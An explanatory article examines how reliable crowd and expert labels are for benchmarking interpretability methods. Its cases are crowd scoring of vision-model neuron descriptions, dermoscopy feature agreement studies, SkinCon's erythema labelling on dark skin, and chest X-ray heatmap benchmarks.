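The remedy is importance sampling, which shows workers the informative images more often and gives each of those images less weight in the average. As a simplified example, suppose 10 images out of 1,000 each contribute 50 to a total and the rest contribute nothing, so the true average is 0.5. Ten random draws would usually miss all ten images and give an estimate of zero. If we instead draw only from those ten, each is 100 times as likely to come up, so we divide its contribution by 100. Every draw then gives 50/100 = 0.5, the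 true average.

Correlation is also an average over images. Each image contributes the product of the unit's value and the concept label, both rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The best sampling plan draws each image with a probability proportional to the size of its product. But the researchers don't know the labels in advance, so they use guesses from SigLIP, a model that estimates how well a phrase fits an image.

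A plan based only on SigLIP could almost never show workers an image that SigLIP had misjudged. The final version therefore makes one draw in five, on average, completely at random:

probability of drawing an image = 0.8 × SigLIP's plan + 0.2 × 1/50,000

This guarantees every image at least a fifth of its ordinary chance of being drawn, so no image can receive more than five times its ordinary weight. The estimate is correct on average over many repetitions of the study, but researchers run the study only once, and their estimate may still be off. An image that SigLIP overlooks, if sampled at the minimum probability, has less than a 0.1% chance of appearing among 180 draws.

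The savings also depend on how well SigLIP recognises the concept. In a simulation with 180 images per unit, SigLIP's sampling plan reduced the average relative error of the correlation from 68% to 9% for the 1,059 units where SigLIP's predictions had an AUC above 0.99. For the 217 units with an AUC below 0.6, which is little better than chance, the error was 27% with either plan. SigLIP's plan would therefore barely reduce the error for specialist concepts that SigLIP cannot recognise. Sampling by the unit's values alone worked less well overall but still clearly beat random sampling, so it may be a better choice for such concepts.

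### Votes and a prior

Three workers then judge each selected image. Oikarinen and colleagues combine the answers with Bayes' rule, but unlike Dawid and Skene they assume the same error rate for all workers, which is 23% in the final version. Each "yes" multiplies the odds that the concept is present by 0.77/0.23, or about 3.3, and each "no" divides them by the same number.

The odds before any votes come from a prior, for which the researchers tried two options. The uniform prior gives every image a 5% chance of containing the concept. The SigLIP prior starts from SigLIP's guess for that particular image. The table shows the probability that the concept is present after three votes, including two cases in which SigLIP is nearly certain:

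| Workers who say "yes" | Majority vote | Uniform prior, 5% | SigLIP prior, 0.1% | SigLIP prior, 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | Present | 66% | 4% | Over 99.9% |
| 2 of 3 | Present | 15% | 0.3% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 of 3 | Absent | 1.5% | Under 0.1% | 99.7% |
| None | Absent | 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 96% |

With the uniform prior, two votes out of three are weak evidence for a rare concept, which is sensible because a 23% error rate produces many false alarms. The SigLIP prior can outweigh even a unanimous vote. If SigLIP gives a concept a 99.9% probability, the highest value allowed in the 2025 version, three "no" votes only reduce it to 96%. Bringing it below 50% would take six unanimous "no" votes. Three unanimous votes can reverse SigLIP's judgment only when its probability is between about 3% and 97%.

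The exact value of the uniform prior has little effect. The researchers found that values from 2% to 20% all worked well, and suggest this is because correlation ignores the scale of the labels. The SigLIP prior has a greater effect because it differs from image to image.

### The revised error rate

Oikarinen and colleagues presented the first version at a workshop in 2025. They estimated the workers' error rate from five units with clear concepts such as "lizard", comparing the answers with ImageNet's own labels. For the final version they ran a larger test, and most of the main figures became less favourable:

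| | First version, 2025 | Final version, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Units in the test | 5 | 10 |
| Images per unit in the test | 300 | 600 |
| Workers' error rate | 13% | 23% |
| Reduction in images from sampling | About 30 times | About 13 times |
| Reduction in answers from Bayes' rule | About 5 times | About 3 times |
| Images and workers per description in the main study | 90 images, 2 workers | 180 images, 3 workers |
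| Expected error of a score, uniform prior | 16% | 25% |
| Expected error of a score, SigLIP prior | 12% | 20% |
| Cost of the main study | $720 | $2,160 |
| Estimated cost without the two methods | $108,000 | About $90,000 |

The final study collected three times as many answers as the first, but its expected errors are larger. Even so, a study with random sampling and majority voting would have cost an estimated 40 times as much to reach the same accuracy.

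A higher error rate also lowers the ceilings calculated earlier. With one worker's labels and a concept found in 1% of images, the highest score a perfect explanation can get falls from 0.21 to 0.13. If errors are independent, a majority of three such workers is wrong 13% of the time, which matches the accuracy given for a single worker in the first version.

Even the 23% figure may not apply to the main study, because the researchers again chose test concepts that seemed fairly unambiguous. The descriptions in the main study included phrases such as "Undetermined Selectivity", which one of the automated methods sometimes returned, and it is hard to see how a worker could pick out images that show this. However, some of the workers' apparent errors may be correct answers. ImageNet gives each image one label, so a worker who says that a photograph of a dog with a tennis ball shows a dog could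 be marked wrong if the label is "tennis ball".

The workers' agreement also casts doubt on the assumption of independent errors. If two workers each err at random on 23% of images, they agree on 0.77² + 0.23² = 65% of them. Agreement by chance is at least 50%, so kappa can be at most 0.29. In the larger test, kappa was 0.395 (Fleiss's version, which allows more than two raters). Either the workers missed concepts much more often than they selected images that lacked them, or they tended to err on the same images. Misses are likely with this task because a worker who hurries will select fewer images.

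The researchers also tried giving each combination of image and concept its own error rate, drawn from a distribution fitted to the workers' answers. The average rate is 23%, but for about one combination in eight it is above 50%, so most workers would be wrong and more votes would make the result worse. But this model gave slightly less accurate scores than the simple one. The researchers suggest that even nine answers per image may be too few to estimate a separate error rate.

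### Better workers or more votes

The same test suggests that the choice of workers matters a lot. Three of the researchers labelled 150 images for each of the ten units, and their kappa was 0.774. In the main study, the workers' kappa was 0.274 for one vision model and 0.191 for the other. The researchers knew the project but were not specialists in lizards, so much of the difference in the test probably comes from their care and shared understanding of the task.

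One study admitted only workers in the United States with more than 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 98%. It paid them 5 cents for 15 images, a task that takes about 15 seconds. For RIVAL10, workers needed a similar record and also had to pass an exam, which 59% of candidates failed.

RIVAL10's precision and recall correspond to an overall error rate of about 8%, which a majority vote of five workers would achieve if each had an error rate of 23% and their errors were independent. The comparison favors RIVAL10, because many of its negative answers are easy, while importance sampling selects images that are likely to contain the concept. Still, an exam costs little, and the final study could have used one together with Bayes' rule.

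### Five ways of describing a unit

The main study compared five automated methods on 100 units from each of two ImageNet classifiers, a convolutional network (ResNet-50) and a vision transformer (ViT-B-16):

- Linear Explanations describes a unit as a weighted sum of concepts, but here it could use only one. It learned which concepts fit from SigLIP's labels.
- CLIP-Dissect matches a unit's values with phrases by using CLIP, another model trained on images and text.
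- INVERT picks the class, or group of classes, that the unit separates best from other images.
- Describe-and-Dissect asks language models to describe the images with the highest values.
- MAIA is a language-model agent that can also generate or edit images to test its ideas.

These are their average correlations in the final version:

| Method | ResNet-50, uniform prior | ResNet-50, SigLIP prior | ViT-B-16, uniform prior | ViT-B-16, SigLIP prior |
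|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.126 | 0.180 | 0.102 | 0.245 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.102 | 0.136 | 0.093 | 0.157 |
| INVERT | 0.098 | 0.147 | 0.064 | 0.117 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.101 | 0.118 | 0.069 | 0.090 |
| MAIA | 0.088 | 0.099 | 0.056 | 0.126 |

Linear Explanations ranks first in every column. *Beyond Top Activations* attributes this to the method's design, since it is the only one of the five methods meant to explain the whole range of a unit's values. The two methods based on language models focus on the highest values, which makes their descriptions too specific.

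The ranks below first are less certain. With the uniform prior, the order is the same for both classifiers and MAIA is last. With the SigLIP prior, MAIA is third for the transformer and INVERT is second for the convolutional network. Most gaps between the lower four methods are small compared with the statistical uncertainty, so the workers' answers alone do little to establish their order.

The size of Linear Explanations' winning lead over CLIP-Dissect also depends on SigLIP. With the SigLIP prior, the lead is clear for both classifiers (p = 0.002 and 0.004). With the uniform prior, it could easily be chance for the transformer (p = 0.43) and just misses the usual significance threshold for the convolutional network (p = 0.06). This matters because Linear Explanations learned its descriptions from SigLIP. If SigLIP mistakes some wolves for huskies, the method may therefore describe a unit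 as "husky", and the SigLIP prior will then tend to favor that description.

The researchers used different versions of SigLIP for the two steps, and they obtained similar results with the newer SigLIP 2 as the prior. But closely related models may well make the same mistakes. The researchers also used SigLIP alone to score a larger group of methods and choose the five that the workers evaluated, so the workers could not correct the error if a good method had scored too low to be included.

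Another test supports part of the ranking without using the crowd's labels or a prior. For classes from other image collections, the researchers found the unit whose description was closest in meaning to each class name, then measured how well that unit picked out images of the class. Linear Explanations did best on all three collections, with an average AUC of 0.787 on the easiest, compared with 0.763 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.697 for Describe-and-Dissect. On the collection of scenes, it led CLIP-Dissect by only 0.727 to 0.726. These results make it unlikely that Linear Explanations ranked first only because of SigLIP's mistakes, but they leave the size of its lead in doubt.

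The low scores are also partly due to the labels. Because the correlations are about 0.2 at best, *Beyond Top Activations* concludes that description methods need to improve or models need to become more interpretable. Some units are hard to describe in a phrase, such as one in the convolutional network that responds to both trains and invertebrates. But with a majority vote among three workers, even a perfect description of a concept found in 1% of images could score only about 0.21.

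### Descriptions that need an expert

Oikarinen and colleagues concede that their statistics cannot make up for knowledge the workers lack. They warn that a crowd may favour simple descriptions over ones that require specialist knowledge, and that specialist fields may need expert raters.

One of the clearest units in the final version responds to Alpine ibex. Suppose it responds to all 50 ibex images in the collection and nothing else, but workers cannot tell an ibex from a bighorn sheep, which also appears in 50 images. If they mark all 100 images for "ibex", the correct description scores 0.71 instead of 1. The vaguer description "wild sheep or goat" also scores 0.71, because the workers mark the same 100 images for it. Bayes' rule does not help distinguish the two descriptions, because the workers agree.

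Hiring zoologists would fix this, but it might also remove much of the saving from sampling. If SigLIP could not recognise the concept either, researchers would need about 13 times as many images for the same accuracy, or more than 2,300 per description. They could save some money by asking one reliable expert about each image instead of three workers. Sampling by the unit's values would reduce the number further.

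### A model as the labeller

Researchers could also leave out the workers and score descriptions with SigLIP alone. *Beyond Top Activations* reports that this produces only about 15% more error than the human study, but still calls human evaluation the gold standard. In the test against ImageNet's labels, SigLIP alone was about as accurate as 800 human answers per description combined with a uniform prior. The main study bought 540 answers per description. At that budget, SigLIP alone would have been more accurate than the workers alone, and combining the two would have been most accurate. The paper recommends relying only on people when the budget exceeds about 1,000 answers.

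Those thresholds come from ordinary ImageNet categories, which SigLIP generally recognises well. They would probably be different for pigment patterns in moles or the plumage of young gulls, since neither SigLIP nor the workers were tested on these. A small set of expert labels would show which source is more accurate for a new subject. Workers also provide a check on SigLIP only if they look at the images themselves. If some of them passed the task to a chatbot, their answers would add another model's mistakes, and their approval records might not reveal this.

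Automated scoring is already the usual method for sparse autoencoders. *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) notes that in most procedures, a one-sentence explanation is written for a feature, and a language model then uses it to predict when the feature will be active. A low score can mean that the feature has no clear meaning, that the explanation is poor, or that the scoring model failed to apply it. In the ibex example, a scoring model that confused ibex with bighorn sheep would give the correct description a low score, as the crowd did.

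## Skin lesion features labelled by experts and by a crowd

Dermatologists examine moles with a dermatoscope, a lighted hand-held magnifier that shows structures just below the skin's surface. They look for features such as pigment networks (a brown mesh), dots, larger globules and blood vessels. Some of these suggest melanoma, the deadliest form of skin cancer. Two panels of experts and the users of a phone app have labelled the same 248 images for such features, so researchers can compare expert and crowd labels.

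### Twenty experts and 31 features

The first panel took part in the EASY study (Expert Agreement Study on Dermoscopy), which tested whether experts agree on 31 features that an international consensus had listed in 2016 (Liopyris, Navarrete-Dechent and colleagues, 2023, *Expert Agreement on the Presence and Spatial Localization of Melanocytic Features*). Experts submitted 964 images, each as a model example of one feature, and the final collection has eight examples per feature. Each image then went to five of twenty experts with more than ten years' experience, who did not know the diagnosis and marked every feature they saw.

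Even with model examples, agreement was excellent for only eight of the 31 features. (The app study described below, which came out earlier, reports seven.) Of the features that experts marked, 22.4% were marked by only one of the five readers. The experts worked without written definitions, so some may have used the same term for different things.

These results also depend on the statistic. For peppering, a scatter of fine grey dots, pairs of readers agreed 92% of the time. Fleiss's kappa for peppering is −0.04, slightly worse than chance, but Gwet's coefficient, another correction for chance, is 0.91. Both values fit a set of 50 judgements in which 48 were "present". Kappa puts chance agreement at 0.96² + 0.04² = 0.923, just above the observed 0.92. Gwet's formula puts it at 2 × 0.96 × 0.04 = 0.077, which gives

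(0.92 − 0.077) / (1 − 0.077) = 0.91

The study's count of eight uses Gwet's coefficient. By Fleiss's kappa, agreement was poor for all but two of the features.

Neither statistic gives a benchmark designer enough information, because every image used to calculate it was a clear example of peppering. A high value shows that experts recognise clear peppering, but not that they would agree when a lesion has none.

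The experts agreed even less about where the features were. Software divided each image into about 1,000 small regions, and the experts marked the regions that contained each feature. They disagreed on 81.5% of the regions that at least one of them had marked. For ten features, the five experts never all marked the same region. A heatmap that matched one expert's markings perfectly could therefore score badly against another's.

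### What merging gains and loses

Liopyris and colleagues then merged similar features into broader ones, which raised agreement in most groups:

| Merged feature | Gwet's coefficient for the separate features | After merging |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Typical 0.83, atypical 0.58, delicate −0.03, broadened −0.19 | 1.00 |
| Globules | Irregular 0.78, brown rim 0.64, cobblestone 0.29, regular −0.03 | 0.90 |
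| Vessels | Six types, from 0.77 (dotted) to 0.18 (polymorphous) | 0.87 |
| Dots | Irregular 0.28, regular 0.20 | 0.29 |

If one reader marks "typical network" and another marks "delicate network", they disagree about two features but agree that there is a network. Merging the network features therefore removes disagreements over the type of network. Merging didn't help with dots, probably because readers disagreed about whether there were any.

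The experts often disagreed about which type of network or globules they saw in the same part of an image, and the diagnosis often depends on the type. In earlier studies, an atypical network multiplied the odds of melanoma by 2 to 9, while a typical network suggests a harmless mole. Irregular globules also point to melanoma, and regular ones to a benign lesion.

A benchmark with merged labels can prefer the less useful explanation. Take 200 lesions, of which 30 have an atypical network, 70 have a typical network and 100 have none. Unit A responds only to atypical networks, and unit B responds to any network. A researcher is looking for the unit that detects the warning sign:

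| Labels | Agreement between two experts (kappa) | Unit A's correlation | Unit B's correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Network", with no errors | 1.00 | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| "Atypical network", with the type wrong in a fifth of networks | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.48 |

The merged labels have perfect agreement but favour unit B. The separate labels correctly identify unit A, even though two experts who made such errors independently would have a kappa of only 0.48. Raising agreement therefore does not always improve a benchmark. But if readers cannot tell the types apart at all, the separate labels contain no more information than the merged ones.

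### The same images in an app

In *Agreement Between Experts and an Untrained Crowd for Identifying Dermoscopic Features* (2023), Kentley and colleagues gave the EASY images to users of DiagnosUs, an app where people compete to label medical images. In another skin-lesion study on the app, *Boosting wisdom of the crowd for medical image annotation*, the ten best users each day won between $1 and $40.

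Kentley and colleagues sorted the 31 features into nine broad ones and kept six. Users saw a tutorial and then judged one feature at a time as present or absent. Between 79 and 111 people rated each feature, for a total of 139,731 ratings. A second panel of seven dermatologists, each with at least five years' experience, did the same tasks in the app. For each feature, the researchers used the ratings from the first five dermatologists to finish.

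The table shows the median Cohen's kappa between pairs of readers in each group. The last column instead compares one app user with the majority of the second panel.

| Feature | First expert panel | App users | Second expert panel | User and second panel's majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dots | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| Globules | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Lines | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.71 |
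| Network structures | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Regression structures | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| Vessels | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.73 |

All three groups agreed most about vessels, and both expert panels found dots or lines the hardest. Kentley and colleagues conclude that the crowd labelled these features about as reliably as the experts.

Dots and globules are hard to tell apart partly because the distinction depends on size. A globule is more than 0.1 mm across, but many of the images have no ruler in view, and more training would not help a reader judge size in those images. The researchers suggest treating dots and globules as one feature, which is sensible because nobody could reliably tell them apart.

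Agreement also depends on how the question is asked. The first panel chose from 31 features, and the researchers merged the answers afterwards. The second panel answered directly about the six broad features and agreed more about dots, globules and networks, but less about lines. The two panels had different members, so the question format may not explain the whole difference.

### Who passed the screening

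Of the 190 app users who gave their profession, half were physicians (23, including two dermatologists) or medical students (72). Most of the 190 said they used the app to improve their skills, and only about a fifth said they did it for money.

The researchers also discarded users who matched the first panel on fewer than 83% of check images. They chose the check images from those on which either none of the five experts or at least three had seen the feature. A user who just passes, and is equally accurate whether the feature is present or absent, has a kappa between 0.62 and 0.65 with the first panel's labels on such images. The screening therefore guaranteed much of the agreement in the last column of the table, at least for images of this kind.

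The contested images, which one or two experts had marked, are a better test. There were 94 of these for dots but only 30 for vessels. Kentley and colleagues compared pairs of users only if both had judged at least 62 of the same images. Vessels, lines and network structures each had fewer than 62 contested images, so the comparisons for these features must include images used for training and screening.

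An overall accuracy threshold is also a weak test for an uncommon feature. Among the clear images for vessels, 66 had the feature and 152 did not, so a user could miss 37 of the 66 and still pass. RIVAL10 avoided this problem by requiring a minimum recall as well as precision.

### A shared mistake about vessels

The users agreed with one another about vessels more than they agreed with the dermatologists, which suggests a shared error. If two users each have a correlation of 0.73 with the truth and err independently, their correlation with each other should be about 0.73 × 0.73 = 0.53. The observed value was 0.80. (Kappa is close to correlation when the readers mark a feature equally often.)

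The same calculation in reverse gives a rough estimate of how well one dermatologist would do. The square root of the second panel's kappa is the correlation that each member would have with the truth if their errors were independent:

| Feature | User and panel majority | Expected between two users | Observed between two users | Estimate for one dermatologist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dots | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
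| Globules | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| Lines | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Network structures | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Regression structures | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| Vessels | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

These estimates treat the panel's majority as correct, and the medians come from different pairs of readers. Even so, vessels are clearly the exception. For the other features, the screened users did about as well as a dermatologist or better, and there is no evidence in the figures that they shared many mistakes.

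Kentley and colleagues offer a plausible cause. "Vessels" covers six types with distinct shapes, and the tutorial did not show several of them. Users who had never seen a corkscrew vessel could easily overlook one. Collecting more votes would not fix this, but a better tutorial might.

The researchers also found that users took longer over images they disagreed on, and they propose sending slow, disputed images to an expert. This would catch many of the difficult cases, but not a vessel that everyone quickly and wrongly marks as absent.

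### How far the result extends

The comparison covers only individual users, so it doesn't show how accurate the crowd's combined label would be. Each image received an average of about 94 ratings per feature. A vote among so many people should remove nearly all independent errors, and might well be more accurate than a single dermatologist on five of the six features.

Collecting that many ratings would be slow for a large archive. The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) archive had almost 70,000 public images when Kentley and colleagues wrote, and they suggest that the crowd could label it within weeks or months. At the study's pace of about 10,000 ratings a day, collecting one rating per image and feature would take six weeks, and collecting 94 would take almost 11 years. They assume a much faster pace, since the app by then received over a million ratings a day across all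 its tasks.

The choice of features is a more serious limitation. Kentley and colleagues dropped shiny white structures, structureless areas and "patterns" because agreement was very poor and there were too few examples. In the EASY study, however, agreement measured by Gwet's coefficient was 0.89 for shiny white streaks, 0.82 for irregular blotches and 0.76 for the blue-whitish veil. All three are signs of melanoma, and the last two belong to structureless areas.

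The EASY study found excellent agreement on seven signs of melanoma. The crowd's labels omit three of these signs and merge the other four into broader categories. Irregular globules, for example, are labelled only as "globules". The crowd's labels therefore cannot be used to test whether a classifier uses any specific one of the seven.

"As reliable as experts" here means only that people who pass a screening test, many of them with medical training, can judge five broad features in well-chosen images about as well as a dermatologist. An independent replication on ordinary images would be valuable, especially since three of the paper's authors work for Centaur Labs, the company behind the app, one of them as chief executive.

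### One set of outlines per image

Other skin datasets rely on expert labels without such a comparison. For its 2018 challenge, ISIC released outlines of five features in 2,594 images: pigment network, negative network, streaks, globules and milia-like cysts. Kentley and colleagues write that a single clinician provided these labels, while ISIC says that dermatology research fellows made them under the supervision of a dermoscopy expert. Both accounts can be true if several fellows shared the work but only one labelled each image. Either way, the labels cannot be used to measure how much the fellows would have disagreed.

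Codella, Rotemberg and colleagues (2019) report in *Skin Lesion Analysis Toward Melanoma Detection 2018* that the best entries reached an average intersection over union of 0.473 for these features. They suggest that poor agreement among experts may be one reason. For the outline of the whole lesion, the best entries scored about 0.84, and three experts had earlier averaged 0.79 with one another on 100 images. Having another expert relabel the five features in a few hundred of the images would show whether 0.473 is a poor result or close to what a second expert would achieve.

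Researchers still use the 2018 labels to check explanations. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026) trains a detector on them and uses it to judge whether edited images show the intended feature. The detector's AUC for pigment network is 0.786. Errors by the fellows and by the detector both lower this figure, and the AUC alone doesn't show how much each contributes.

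The same paper also uses expert labels from Derm7pt, a collection that distinguishes typical from atypical networks. A second model is trained on graded labels, with 0 for no network, 0.5 for a typical one and 1 for an atypical one. But the AUC calculation merges the two types by treating every label above 0 as "present". The model could therefore confuse typical with atypical networks and still get a high AUC.

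The EASY images allow a better test because the separate markings of all five readers are public. A researcher could score a heatmap against each reader and report the range. If an explanation scores higher than the others against all five readers, that is much stronger evidence in its favour than a higher score against a single set of outlines. But with only 248 images, small differences between explanations would be hard to detect.

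### Who labelled SkinCon

*SkinCon* (Daneshjou, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) covers a wider range of skin diseases and uses ordinary clinical photographs, 3,230 from the Fitzpatrick 17k collection and 656 from Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI). The paper describes the dataset as densely annotated by dermatologists. Two dermatologists chose the 48 concepts, such as "plaque", "scale" and "ulcer", from the standard vocabulary of their field, but a single dermatologist with six years' experience then labelled each photograph.

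That amounts to more than 186,000 yes-or-no labels, although the dermatologist only had to mark the concepts that were present, about three per photograph. A blank can mean that she rejected a concept or that she overlooked it in the list. The crowd workers tested by Ramaswamy and colleagues missed more concepts when the list was longer, and even an expert may miss some in a list of 48.

Daneshjou and colleagues checked the labels in two ways. First, another dermatologist reviewed 323 photographs and agreed with 1,056 of 1,082 labels, or 97.6%. She saw the existing labels and marked the ones she agreed with, so this check could find wrongly applied labels but not missing ones. Seeing the first dermatologist's labels may also have made her more likely to agree with them.

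In the second check, two other dermatologists labelled 956 photographs without seeing the original labels. They agreed with SkinCon's labels 92% of the time on the Fitzpatrick photographs and 94% on those from DDI. Most concepts are absent from most photographs, so a person who marked nothing would also have agreed often, about 93.5% and 94.7% of the time if the figures cover all 48 concepts. In that case, the dermatologists' kappas, which correct for chance agreement, would be roughly 0.34 and 0.40.

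These estimates are averages, and agreement may be much better for an obvious concept such as an ulcer, so a benchmark should report agreement for each concept separately. Some of the disagreement is probably unavoidable because several definitions depend on size. For example, a macule is a flat lesion smaller than 1 cm, and a patch is a larger one. Daneshjou and colleagues acknowledge that judging size from a photograph is subjective, and readers had the same problem with dots and globules.

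### Redness on dark skin

The average also hides differences between patients. In *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned*, Li, Bigliardi-Qi and colleagues (2026) compared SkinCon's labels for light and dark skin within the same disease. For erythema, or redness, the odds of a positive label on dark skin were 0.17 times those on light skin. At that ratio, if SkinCon's dermatologist marked erythema in 80% of the photographs of a disease on light skin, they would mark it in about 40% of those on dark skin. The labels for papules and scale, which do not depend on colour, showed no clear difference.

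Annotators who were not dermatologists assigned the skin types used in the audit. Li and colleagues repeated the analysis with a second set of skin types from Centaur Labs, and the result held.

Redness is harder to see on dark skin, so the most plausible explanation is that the dermatologist missed it, but this is hard to confirm. Li and colleagues took photographs that SkinCon labels as free of erythema and searched their captions from another project, which dermatologists had checked. The captions mentioned redness in about 30% of these photographs on both light and dark skin. If SkinCon had missed more cases on dark skin, the share should be higher there. But the numbers are small, and the dermatologists who checked the captions had only the same photographs to judge from.

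The answer also depends on what the label is supposed to mean. If "erythema" means redness visible in the photograph, the lower rate on dark skin may be largely correct. If it means inflamed skin, which can look violet or dusky on dark skin, the label is probably missing from many images that should have it.

In the second case, a good explanation would score too low. Suppose 80 of 100 light-skinned patients and 80 of 100 dark-skinned patients have erythema, but the labels record 80 and 40. A unit that detects all 160 cases has a correlation of 0.61 with the labels, while a unit that misses the same 40 cases as the dermatologist has a correlation of 1. Adding more dermatologists might not help, because they could miss the same faint signs in the same photographs. Li and colleagues recommend guidelines that describe how each sign looks on dark skin.

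They also trained a concept model on SkinCon, and it reproduced the pattern on photographs outside its training data, with an odds ratio of 0.25. Software for finding label errors did not solve the problem. Three methods, tested on the cases where a caption mentioned redness but SkinCon did not record it, had AUCs of 0.48, 0.63 and 0.65. Simply ranking the photographs by how often SkinCon records erythema for the disease gave an AUC of 0.72, though this result may be inflated if the caption writers mentioned redness because they expected it.

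One of the three methods flags labels to which the trained model assigns a low probability. It flagged "present" labels for erythema three to four times as often on dark skin as on light skin, and "absent" labels only about half as often. Acting on these flags would have widened the difference by removing still more erythema labels from dark skin.

### Scoring explanations against SkinCon

Daneshjou and colleagues judged their example explanations mainly by whether they made medical sense. They built a concept bottleneck model that predicts whether a lesion is malignant, then examined the weight it gave each concept. Ulcers and visible small vessels raised the predicted chance of malignancy, as a dermatologist would expect. Scars lowered it, even though some cancers look like scars or return near one. The model's AUC for malignancy on DDI was only 0.64 overall and 0.54 on the darkest skin.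 Sensible weights are reassuring but do not show that the model recognised the concepts correctly.

More recent work trains models to reproduce the labels. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Linguistic Concept Unified Learning for Cross-Site Interpretable Dermatology Image Diagnosis*, use all 48 concepts and report measures such as AUC and F1 for the diagnosis. They also use a vision-language model to describe each photograph based on its concept labels. If SkinCon's labels for a photograph omit erythema, the description may omit it too, and the model being trained then learns the same mistake from both the labels and the description.

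Their test set has 369 photographs from the Fitzpatrick collection, which is too few for the rarest concepts. SkinCon has only five Fitzpatrick photographs labelled "abscess", so a test set of this size would typically contain at most one. Li and colleagues use only the 22 concepts with more than 50 positive examples, which is safer.

The choice of photographs also needs care. Wu and colleagues' training, validation and test sets total 3,690 Fitzpatrick photographs. This is exactly SkinCon's 3,230 plus the 460 that its dermatologist marked as unsuitable, so the sets seem to include the unsuitable ones. Fitzpatrick 17k also contains many near-duplicates, and Li and colleagues kept only 2,217 of the 3,230 photographs after removing them. If a near-copy of a test photograph is in the training set, a model can repeat the label from training, including any error, and be scored as having recognised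 the concept.

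## Heatmaps checked against radiologists' and lay people's outlines

The EASY study showed that experts' outlines differ, so a heatmap that fits one expert's outline badly may still fit it as well as another expert's outline does. CheXlocalize, a benchmark of chest X-rays, tests this by having a second group of radiologists outline the same findings. A benchmark of everyday photographs instead adds up the marks of ten lay people per image.

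### Overlap and the pointing game

Most of these benchmarks report two scores, intersection over union and the hit rate from a test called the pointing game. Intersection over union compares the hottest region of the heatmap with the outline. *XAI Benchmark for Visual Explanation* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2023) defines the hit rate as the share of images in which the heatmap's highest point falls inside the outline.

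The two scores can disagree. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021), which introduced CheXlocalize, shows a heatmap for fluid around the lung that has an overlap of only 0.078 but still counts as a hit. In another example, a radiologist's outline overlaps the reference by 0.682, but the point chosen as most representative lies outside the reference.

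Overlap also depends heavily on the size of the region. If a region is ρ times as large as the outline, its score cannot exceed 1/ρ, even if it covers the outline completely. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (Qiu, 2026) measured this ratio for two standard methods. Class activation mapping adds up a network's last activation maps, weighted by how much each counts towards the class, and Grad-CAM takes the weights from gradients instead. In one network, the typical box around the hot region was 5.92 times the size of the radiologist's box for class activation mapping, which limits the score to 0.17, and 2.80 times for Grad-CAM, which limits it to 0.36.

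### A second group of radiologists

Two board-certified radiologists drew CheXlocalize's reference outlines for ten findings on X-rays from Stanford Hospital. Three other board-certified radiologists then outlined the same findings and marked the most representative point of each. Both groups knew from the dataset's labels which findings were present, so they could disagree only about where the findings were.

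Saporta and colleagues tested seven saliency methods, three on each of three network designs and four on just one. Grad-CAM with the DenseNet-121 network generally did best. The table compares its scores against the reference outlines with those of the three radiologists. The percentages come from the 2022 preprint, and some differ in the version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

| | Overlap | Hit rate |
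|---|---|---|
| Findings on which Grad-CAM was significantly worse | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Findings on which Grad-CAM was significantly better | 2 of 10 | None |
| Average shortfall | 26.6% | 29.4% |
| Shortfall for lung lesions | 76.2% | 65.9% |

The gap was largest for findings that were small, had complex shapes or appeared in several places on one X-ray. Heatmaps could be poor even for findings the network classified well. The network detected support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, with an AUC of 0.969, but the heatmap's peak fell on the device in only 36% of cases.

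The radiologists' scores are needed to interpret these results because the same small difference in drawing lowers the overlap far more on a small finding. Suppose two radiologists see the same lesion, but one draws the outline two pixels further out on every side. If the smaller outline is a square 100 pixels wide, the overlap is 100²/104², or 0.92. If it is 10 pixels wide, the overlap is 10²/14², or 0.51. A heatmap that scores 0.45 on the small lesion is nearly as close to the reference as the second radiologist, while the same score on the large lesion is poor. Without the radiologists' scores, a researcher would attribute both low scores to the heatmap.

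Like a crowd vote, the comparison cannot reveal a shared mistake, such as a faint edge that all five radiologists leave outside their outlines.

Heatmaps can exceed the human score on CheXlocalize, as Grad-CAM did on the overlap measure for atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) and consolidation (air spaces filled with fluid or other material). *CheXseg* (2021) reports a larger lead for a model that learned from both expert outlines and heatmaps. Its overlap was 30% higher than the radiologists' for fluid around the lung and 156% higher for atelectasis. Since overlap cannot exceed 1, the radiologists must have scored below 0.4 on atelectasis. A model that trains on expert outlines can learn where those experts usually draw a vague edge, which a radiologist from outside the group would not know. *Beyond Diagnosis* (2025), which uses CheXlocalize to test language models that accept images, describes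 the human score as a performance ceiling, but it is better understood as the level that another expert typically reaches.

Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that either the heatmap or the network may be responsible for a poor score. Their main comparison leaves out findings that the network failed to detect, which removes some of the network's errors but not cases where it detected a finding by relying on the wrong part of the image. *MedicalPatchNet* has the same problem. It uses CheXlocalize to compare heatmaps from its own patch-based classifier with those from Grad-CAM and two similar methods applied to an ordinary network. Because the heatmaps explain different networks, a higher score could mean either a better explanation or a network that relies more on the disease itself.

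### How much of the score comes from position

Some findings nearly always appear in the same place, so a heatmap can score well without responding to the individual X-ray. To measure this effect, Qiu moved each heatmap's box without resizing it, by shifting it, placing it at random or centring it on the image. The heatmap had to beat whichever of these placements scored best for that finding.

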